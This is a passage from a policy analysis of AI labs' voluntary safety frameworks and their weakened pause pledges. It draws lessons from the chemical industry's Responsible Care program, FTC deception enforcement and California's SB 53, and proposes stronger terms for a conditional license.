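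The frameworks themselves are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most could do much better without inventing new practices, even if it may be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them.

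The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) checked whether nine companies had kept the Seoul promise. Some of its information on implementation comes from the companies themselves.

| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Framework | Grade for framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, mostly implemented | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published, partly implemented | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, partly implemented | C |
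| Meta | Yes | Published, mostly implemented | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Published, partly implemented | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | None | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | None | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | None | F |

Z.ai and Mistral signed the commitments but published nothing, and they got the same two grades as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which hadn't signed. Signing seems to have made no difference at Z.ai and Mistral so far.

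The grades are partly a matter of opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The complaint is fair for some of the criteria, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised.

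### Promises weakened, missed and withdrawn

The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous threshold. The usual reason is competition. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment publicly.

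The argument has some force, since one lab's pause may do little if its customers move to another. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, which is when the new wording stops requiring a pause. The institute's reviewers thought such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

These changes would not breach a license that only required a lab to have a framework. The nonprofit would have to specify which promises the lab may not remove, and a lab would be much more reluctant to accept that.

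Companies have also missed deadlines. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published one about three weeks later, saying the first release was experimental. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

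Labs have abandoned some older promises entirely. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta banned military uses of their AI, then reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI.

### Selection, imitation and pressure

A company that signs and then behaves well may have been planning to do so anyway. The White House scores are consistent with this selection effect. The seven companies that signed first met 69 percent of the criteria on average, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, but the forum also publishes guidance on safety frameworks, so membership may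 have helped them comply.

A second possibility is that one lab's framework becomes the pattern for others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 policies. All cover accountability and future updates, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, so others may have copied its structure. But the Seoul text also contained instructions for companies to write about thresholds and what they would do on reaching them, and companies that follow the same instructions will produce similar documents.

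Labs can also copy each other's weaker promises. One of the institute's reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But OpenAI had added its clause about competitors in April 2025, months before Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause.

Staff, customers and the press can also put pressure on a company. In May 2024, after press reports and an outcry among current and former staff, OpenAI released most former employees from agreements not to criticize it, though no license required this. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more companies now answer its survey. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and answering a survey takes a company little effort. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025)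 reports that five leading companies took part in the survey behind the December 2025 index. Five did again in 2026, but xAI failed to respond for the first time.

Measuring the effect of a promise requires data from before and after it was made. Suppose that companies that sign go from running 60 percent of recommended tests to running 75 percent, while the rest go from 30 to 40 percent. The signers end up 35 points ahead, but they were 30 points ahead before signing. If both groups would otherwise have improved equally, the promise accounts for about 5 points of the lead.

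If the other companies improved because they copied the signers, the promise did more good than the 5 points in this comparison suggest. To detect imitation, a researcher could check whether specific tests or phrases from a signer's framework later appear in the frameworks of companies that never signed. Changes made under pressure should closely follow a leak, an open letter or a lost contract.

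The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment. A nonprofit could take a large group of small AI developers, offer its tool to a random half in return for a commitment, and give it to the other half unconditionally. A year later, it could compare how the two groups test their models. There are too few frontier labs to run the experiment on them alone, and small developers may respond differently, but it would still test the proposal more directly than any existing study.

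### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Economists have studied a similar exchange for decades. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole chemical industry fell. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 by requiring every member to adopt Responsible Care, a set of principles and over 100 management practices covering pollution, safety and relations with local communities. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose such codes mainly in industries that the public distrusts, and that firms can get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

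Companies committed to a code of conduct in return for membership, much as a lab would make public commitments in return for an audit tool. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of the code's first years, found that it had never done so. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members also assessed their own progress.

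#### What King and Lenox found

King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, so they could see what happened before and after the program began. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. A plant's relative emissions were

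*R* = *E* − *P*,

where *E* is what the plant emitted and *P* is the predicted amount. A plant that emits 120 units when similar plants emit 100 has an excess of 20. King and Lenox put these differences on a common scale and averaged them for each firm, giving more weight to its larger plants.

Members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than similar firms. The program may have attracted polluters because they had the most to gain from looking responsible. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left. Their results therefore give no sign that Responsible Care helped its members improve, but they are weaker evidence that it made them worse.

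The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 because nonmembers improved faster. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with nonmembers would miss the program's main benefit. A framework requirement could similarly put pressure on labs that refuse it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but shouldn't directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. In several versions of the analysis, toxic air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher at members'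 plants than at equivalent non-members' plants. They assumed that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't spread to the firm's other plants, which may not always be true.

The program looks better on accidents. Members' plants seem to have had fewer of them than comparable plants over the same years.

#### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care began requiring certification by outside auditors in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

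The industry's own figures are more favorable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 percent since 2017 and that outside auditors check nearly 1,200 facilities. But this doesn't show that membership caused the fall, since emissions also fell at nonmembers' plants in the 1990s.

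The most likely explanation for the disappointing results is that the code requires companies to have certain procedures but doesn't limit their emissions. An auditor can truthfully certify that a plant has a waste reduction program even if the plant releases as much as before. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a lab had followed every step of its framework even if the framework allowed the lab to release a dangerous model.

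#### Monitoring and sanctions

Other programs suggest that outside checks work better when backed by a credible penalty. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which had the support of a powerful regulator. That body twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the penalty was not the only difference.

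In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) identifies two problems that penalties could reduce. Bad performers may join to hide among good ones, and members may stop making an effort once they are in. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programs and found that those without explicit sanctions tended to attract dirtier firms, while the threat of sanctions prevented this.

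Commitments can sometimes work without strong penalties. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard that requires outside audits but not public disclosure of the results. They reported in 2005 that, among more than 3,000 major US air polluters, certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. This conflicts somewhat with the results for Responsible Care, perhaps because of differences in what the auditors check or which firms choose to join.

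In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest AI commitment, a White House accord that calls for independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. The accord is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects.

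Auditors will need something definite to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who simply grades each promise will have to make many subjective judgments. It suggests turning promises into specific controls, which are also easier for staff to follow. For instance, "we test models for dangerous capabilities" might become a rule that nobody can release a model until a named manager has signed the test report.

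### When breaking a promise is illegal

A voluntary promise can become enforceable because it is illegal for companies to deceive their customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive, and customers don't need to have signed a contract.

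The FTC has long used this power to enforce privacy policies. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and accepted an order about its future conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind, so a lab that broke its framework would be more likely to receive an order first, with large penalties if it then disobeyed.

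The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation means that the companies' lawyers have to compare what the companies said about safety with what they did, though it isn't a finding that either company deceived anyone.

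A case about a framework could fail if the broken promise didn't matter to customers. A parent might well choose a chatbot because its maker promised protections for children, but few people choose one for its policy on biological weapons. Vague promises are also hard to prove false. Companies therefore have a legal reason to write vaguely, and a tool maker that lets labs draft their own commitments should expect vague ones.

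Private plaintiffs have tried similar claims. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike in California, alleging that it had made false statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's highest court let the case proceed in 2002, and Nike settled the next year by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to a labor monitoring group. In 2004 California voters restricted such suits to people who have lost money or property. Someone whose only complaint is that a lab broke its framework would now have trouble suing under the law Kasky used.

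### What a license could add where the law requires a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires the largest developers to do much of what the proposed license condition would require. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

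The law forbids false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Enforcement doesn't depend on whether the promise mattered to consumers, and a company is bound by its commitments until it changes them.

SB 53 also requires things that companies hadn't promised. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act sets a general limit of 72 hours. The institute observes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so some of the improvement in 2026 probably came from the law rather than voluntary promises.

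For a company under SB 53, a license that only requires publishing a framework would add almost nothing. A license could still do more in a few areas.

A conditional license could apply to developers below the law's thresholds or outside its practical reach. These include some of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments but never published a safety framework, although they can use the free tools already available.

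A license could also require better content. SB 53 specifies which subjects companies must cover but largely leaves the thresholds to them. The institute found that frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who can stop a release. A license could require a lab to state in advance which test scores would delay a release and name the person who decides.

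Advance notice would be another useful license term. Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework first and explain the change up to 30 days later. A license could require the lab to announce the change 60 days before it takes effect, which would give staff, customers and journalists time to object while the old promise still applied.

Finally, a license could give someone other than the attorney general a reason to act. The attorney general may have other priorities, but a nonprofit that supplies an audit service can watch a handful of labs closely and withhold the next round of tests. Labs would resist these stronger terms much more than a basic framework requirement.
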